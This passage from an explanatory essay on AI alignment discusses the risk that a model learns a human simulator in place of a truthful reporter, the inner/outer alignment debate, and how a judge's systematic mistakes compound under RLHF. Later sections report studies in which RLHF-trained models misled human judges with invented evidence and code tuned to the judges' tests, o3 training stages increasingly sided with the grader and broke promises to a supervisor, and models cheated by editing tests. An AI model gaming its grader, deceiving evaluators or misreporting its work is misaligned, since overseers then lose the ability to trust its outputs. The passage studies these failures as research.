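A rough calculation shows how few systematic errors may lead a learner to choose the simulator over the truthful function. Suppose the learner chooses the function with the shortest total description, counting the bits needed to write down the function and record the labels. A label to which the function gives probability u takes −log₂ u bits to record. If each function gives its own answer a probability of 99 per cent, a label that contradicts that answer takes 6.6 bits, and one that matches it takes almost none. If the truthful function is 10,000 bits shorter than the simulator, about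 1,500 systematic errors are enough to cancel its advantage. That is 15 per cent of 10,000 labels, but only 0.15 per cent of a million, so collecting more labels of the same quality makes the learner more likely to choose the simulator.

Networks do not minimise description length exactly, but any fixed preference for the truthful function faces the same difficulty. Christiano and colleagues suggest several ways to reduce the errors. Training could penalise an answer only when a person is confident that some alternative is better. An AI critic could point out how the person might be mistaken, so that she withholds judgement in doubtful cases. Developers could look for the few examples that most affect the reporter's answers in confusing situations, and relabel or discard them. Christiano and colleagues are fairly hopeful about these methods, and think the harder problem is the tie that remains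 when the labels are perfect.

### Which function would training find?

The truthful function seems simpler, which is one reason to expect a model to learn it. To report on the diamond, the translator needs only a model of how the predictor represents diamonds and rooms. The simulator needs a model of everything a person would infer from the footage. It also seems to need more computation, because it has to compute the person's beliefs for every question, while the translator can reuse the predictor's computations.

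Christiano and colleagues argue that neither advantage is guaranteed, because the length of the translator depends on how far the predictor's concepts are from human ones, while the length of the simulator depends only on how people think. They illustrate this with the Game of Life, a grid of cells that live or die by three simple rules. Suppose the predictor tracks single cells, while people see only larger objects that move and collide. The translator must store the pattern of cells that makes up each object, and the simulator must store how people expect the objects to behave. As the objects get larger, the patterns lengthen faster than the descriptions of behaviour, and eventually the simulator is shorter than the translator.

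Pretraining could favour learning either the true function or the labels people give. As Burns and colleagues pointed out, it can give a language model both the ability to answer correctly and practice at predicting people's mistakes. A model that simulates human judges could reuse what it learned from that practice instead of learning to predict people from scratch.

Researchers have looked for training penalties that would rule out the simulator. Alignment Research Center's *ELK prize results* discusses rewarding reporters whose answers vary more or depend more on the predictor's internal state. The simulator can still earn this reward by using the internal state as a source of random numbers to choose among the situations a person would consider possible. This makes its answers more variable but no more truthful.

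Christiano and colleagues reject a training procedure as soon as they can describe one plausible case in which it fails, because they want methods that will still work on systems far more capable than people. Their counterexamples therefore show that training could produce a simulator, but not how often it would.

The experiments on weak teachers and false sums had mixed results. Students copied more of their teachers' mistakes when those mistakes were easy to predict. But the networks that memorised false sums showed that a model can compute the correct answer and still output a different one. None of these networks had learned as much about its oracle as a large language model has learned about people.

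### Is the objective at fault, or generalisation?

Alignment researchers often divide failures into outer alignment failures, where the training objective rewards the wrong behaviour, and inner alignment failures, where the trained model doesn't pursue that objective. They disagree about how to classify a model that performs perfectly in training but fails later, as a human simulator would.

*“Inner Alignment Failures” Which Are Actually Outer Alignment Failures*, a forum post, argues that if training fully optimises its objective, any failure to generalise is an outer alignment failure. If a model gets the best possible score in training and then behaves badly, the objective gave its best score to a bad model. On this view, inner alignment fails only when training falls short of the optimum, for instance because part of the model exploits a weakness in the search.

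Evan Hubinger, who helped introduce the distinction, replied that he judges the objective separately from the training data. An objective is outer aligned if, given perfect optimisation and unlimited data, every model that is optimal under it behaves well. Those data include every input the model will receive in use, so a model that fails only on inputs unlike its training data can still have been trained on an outer-aligned objective.

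One objection in the thread was that the mixture of inputs still matters, because a learner may accept errors on rare inputs to do better on common ones. The reply was that in supervised learning "perfect loss requires being correct on every data point", however rare. A further reply was that this holds only if identical inputs always have the same label. With enough MRI scans, some patients with cancer and some without would have identical images. The best label for such an image would depend on which group was more common, and that could change between training and use. Hubinger's side replied that the definition was meant to remove problems of generalisation, while the other side wanted a definition that separated out those problems in cases where they actually occur.

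The exchange leaves out the possibility that the labels are wrong. A model with perfect loss would then copy every mistake. If the radiologist labels every scan, including the faint ones, and always makes the same mistakes, the objective is at fault under either definition.

Suppose a doctor labels only clear scans and gets them right. Whether the objective passes Hubinger's test then depends on how we imagine extending the data to faint scans. If the hospital used her labels for those too, unlimited data would favour a model that simulates her, and the objective would fail. If it used biopsy results, unlimited data would favour a model that reports the truth, and the objective would pass. The actual training set and model are the same in both cases.

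The thread ended in partial agreement. In an update, the post's author accepted that separating generalisation from the objective was reasonable, though the names were misleading, and restated the argument that a good objective, full optimisation and no generalisation error together produce an aligned system. Others doubt the value of the two categories. *Pop quiz* describes asking more than ten full-time alignment researchers to classify two failures. Most called the first an outer alignment failure and almost all called the second an inner one, although the second was the same failure described in more detail. Alex Turner argues, in an essay summarised in CHAI's *Inner and Outer Alignment Decompose One Hard Problem Into Two Extremely Hard Problems* (2023), that developers make the task harder by first trying to write everything they want into a loss function and then trying to make the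 system care only about that loss.

Whatever the problem is called, the remedy depends on whether the training labels are right. If people systematically mislabel some training examples, a developer needs to get better labels for those examples or correct for the errors. If the labels are right but fit both the true function and the function that predicts people's labels, the developer needs trusted labels for cases that people would get wrong, or a training method that prefers the true function.

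### When the verdicts shape the answers

A radiologist's labels do not change which scans arrive. In *On the Ethics of Building AI in a Responsible Manner*, Shalev-Shwartz, Shammah and Shashua (2020) use this point to distinguish two kinds of misalignment. In strategic misalignment, the learner changes the world while optimising its reward. In agnostic misalignment, the learner only fits the world as it is, and any harm follows later. Their example of the latter is a film recommender that learns viewers' tastes from existing data and leads people to watch for hours on end only after its release.

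Their example of the strategic kind is a fleet of self-driving cars that continue to learn on the road. The reward favours avoiding accidents, driving smoothly and keeping to the legal speed, but it does not include carrying passengers. One day all the cars stop and the passengers get out. The cars then lock their doors and drive along the motorway at exactly the legal speed, with nobody aboard to disrupt the driving.

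Shalev-Shwartz and colleagues prove that learning from fixed data is never strategic. They treat each training example as a state of the world and the model's answer as an action. The answer does not affect which example comes next, so the sequence of states is the same for every model. Their test of alignment depends only on the states, and therefore gives every model the same result.

The theorem cannot show that a model's answers are right. A model that reverses its answer on every faint scan passes the test, because it leaves the scans and labels as they were. The theorem rules out only the harm a model could cause by changing the world to get a better score.

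Reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF) removes that protection because the model affects what its judge sees. People rate the model's answers, a second model learns to predict the ratings, and training makes highly rated answers more likely.

Suppose 1 per cent of a model's answers are good, and a judge approves 95 per cent of the good answers and 5 per cent of the bad ones. Out of 10,000 answers, she approves 95 of the 100 good ones and 495 of the 9,900 bad ones. Only 95 of the 590 approved answers, or about 16 per cent, are good, even though she judged 95 per cent of all the answers correctly.

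The effect of a judge's mistakes on training depends on whether they are random. Suppose she misjudges 5 per cent of good answers and 5 per cent of bad ones, and each round of training makes the model produce answers in the proportions she approved in the round before. If her mistakes are random, each round multiplies the odds of a good answer by 0.95/0.05 = 19. But if the bad answers she approves are all of one kind that always fools her, the first round removes every other kind of bad answer. She then approves all the remaining bad answers and only 95 per cent of the good ones, so the odds of a good answer fall by 5 per cent in each later round.

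| Rounds of selection | Good answers, random mistakes | Good answers, systematic mistakes | Approval, systematic mistakes |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 1% | 1% | 5.9% |
| 1 | 16% | 16% | 99.2% |
| 2 | 78% | 15% | 99.2% |
| 20 | almost 100% | 7% | 99.7% |

Random mistakes only slow training, much as they only increase the number of labels a supervised learner needs. Systematic mistakes do far more damage here than in a fixed dataset. A classifier that copied all of this judge's labels would be wrong on 5 per cent of the original answers. The earlier bound on true risk limits the harm in that case because the model and the oracle are measured on the same inputs. Selection changes the inputs, and after one round the judge is wrong about roughly 85 per cent of the answers she sees.

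Supervised learning can produce this effect too, not just reinforcement learning. When a developer repeatedly collects answers that a judge approved and fine-tunes a model on them, each step is supervised, but the judge's verdicts determine what the next model learns to write.

Checking the results won't reveal the problem either if the checker makes the same mistakes. Shalev-Shwartz and colleagues prove that if a person approves every one of about 300 randomly chosen results, a developer can be 95 per cent confident that at most 1 per cent of all results are bad. Their proof assumes that the person can always recognise a bad result, and they warn that this may not be true. They imagine a chatbot that makes people happier by gradually making them less intelligent, which an observer might never notice.

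### Approval and correctness after training

An early experiment with human judges found that approval could rise much faster than correctness. In *Language Models Learn to Mislead Humans via RLHF*, Wen, Zhong and colleagues (2024) trained two models with about 7 billion weights, far weaker than current systems. One chose between two answers to questions about long passages and argued for its choice, and the other wrote programs. Both tasks had answer keys, so the researchers could measure correctness separately from approval.

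Wen and colleagues first trained the models to imitate examples, then trained them with reinforcement learning. For the reading task, they tried two reward models, one based on people's judgements of similar arguments and the other on general chatbot preferences. For programming, they had too few human judgements to train a reward model, so they rewarded programs that passed the two easiest tests. A pilot study had shown that people usually checked programs with a few simple tests of their own.

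The researchers then hired 35 people experienced in reading and question-answering, and 10 students experienced in programming, to judge answers from before and after reinforcement learning. The judges had three minutes for each reading question and ten for each program, did not know which model they were judging, and earned more for correct verdicts.

| Task and reward | Rise in approval | Judges' error rate, before and after | Wrong answers approved, before and after |
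|---|---|---|---|
| Reading, task-specific reward | 6.0 points | 42.9% → 58.5% | 41.0% → 65.1% |
| Reading, general reward | 9.4 points | 40.8% → 48.2% | 46.7% → 70.2% |
| Programming | 14.3 points | 31.3% → 45.7% | 29.6% → 47.9% |

Correctness barely improved in any of the three cases. With the task-specific reward, the reading judges ended up wrong more than half the time. The last column covers only questions that both versions of the model got wrong, so the rise in that column did not come from a change in which questions the model failed. The judges did not become careless either, since they used the full three minutes on the reading questions both before and after training and spent slightly longer on the later programs.

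The trained reading model's arguments for wrong answers contained more convincing invented evidence and fewer contradictions. The trained programming model wrote code that was harder to read but passed the judges' own tests. In one example, its program passed every test the judge wrote but only 26.8 per cent of the official tests, compared with 58.3 per cent for the earlier version.

When Wen and colleagues rewarded correctness itself, the models became more accurate, and their remaining errors misled people far less often. The cause was therefore probably the flawed reward, not reinforcement learning itself. Before reinforcement learning, the models had learned only by imitation, and people already approved many of their wrong answers. The increase after reinforcement learning does not carry over to a model fitted once to a fixed set of labels. Such a model may copy mistakes, but its training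 does not reward it for finding new ways to fool the judge.

Wen and colleagues also tried to detect wrong programs from the model's internal activations. A similar method had worked almost perfectly on a model that researchers had deliberately trained to write flawed code, but here it did little better than chance. The model may not have represented its programs as wrong, or it may have represented this in a way the detector could not find. In either case, developers could not simply use the activations instead of the model's answer to learn what was true.

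### Models that side with their grader

A model trained against an automatic grader could learn yet another function, which is to give whatever answers the grader rewards. When the grader rewards what the developers want, this function gives the same answers as the intended one. In *Measuring Reward-Seeking via Contrastive Belief Updates*, Højmark, Scheurer and colleagues (2026) separated the two functions by changing what models believed about their grader.

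Researchers made two copies of a model and fine-tuned each on thousands of invented documents, such as memos, news articles and research papers. In the first copy's documents, the grader preferred single quotation marks in code and OpenAI's leadership preferred double ones. The second copy's documents reversed these preferences. Neither set of documents showed a model acting on either preference. If the first copy then used single quotation marks more often than the second, the model was following the grader's preference over the leadership's.

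Both preferences had to appear together because, in early trials with only one, models tended to assume that everyone else shared it. A model that wanted to please its users might then adopt the grader's style, assuming users liked it too. Højmark and colleagues also tested the method on three versions of gpt-oss-120b, an OpenAI model with downloadable weights. They had trained one version to please the grader, one to please users and one to please OpenAI's leadership. The method usually identified the right target, but on three of four sets of tasks it showed the user-pleasing version leaning slightly towards the grader. The researchers attribute this to weak training of that version, since the original model already favoured the grader.

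Researchers examined four stages of a reinforcement-learning run for OpenAI's o3 that aimed to improve capabilities and included no safety training. On average across 14 sets of coding tasks, the models increasingly sided with the grader against users, OpenAI's leadership and a fictional EU law. Their preferences among the other three changed much less. The shift towards the grader was clear on some tasks and uncertain on others.

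Another test put honesty at stake. The model had to promise a supervisor not to use a certain file-editing tool, but could finish its task only by using it. The table shows how often it broke the promise:

| Stage of training | Grader rewards finishing the task, leadership wants honesty | Grader rewards honesty, leadership wants the task finished |
|---|---|---|
| Early | 40% | 24% |
| Late | 87% | 9% |

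The gap grew from 16 to 78 percentage points. The late model already broke the promise about 87 per cent of the time before it saw any documents, so the documents had the most effect when they described a grader that rewarded honesty. The model then usually kept its promise, even though the documents also said that its developers wanted the task finished. A second test, in which the model could falsify a report to regulators, showed a similar pattern.

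Højmark and colleagues also studied models that had learned to cheat by editing the tests when Redwood Research trained them with reinforcement learning on programming tasks. On short programming tasks, beliefs about the grader shifted the choice of style by an average of 33 percentage points in the original gpt-oss-120b and 86 points in the version that had learned to cheat. For Kimi K2.5, the shift rose only from 2 to 15 points.

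The evidence for a trend during training comes from a single run, mostly on short programming tasks, and the models had not yet had the safety training that normally precedes release. Fine-tuning on the documents might also have changed more than the intended beliefs, although that would not easily explain why the effect grew between stages much more for the grader than for the other authorities. There are signs of similar behaviour elsewhere. Højmark and colleagues cite Anthropic's finding that Claude Opus 4.8 showed internal signs of awareness of a grader in about 5 per cent of sampled training episodes, although neither the prompt nor the model had mentioned one.

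The increase during the o3 run and the effect of training on tasks that reward cheating both come from reinforcement learning. They give no reason to expect a network fitted to a fixed file of nodule labels to start seeking approval, because no grader rewards its outputs. But supervised learning can still teach this behavior. The three test versions of gpt-oss-120b learned from supervised examples whose approval to seek, so a developer who fine-tunes a model on the answers of an approval-seeking system could end up with another one.
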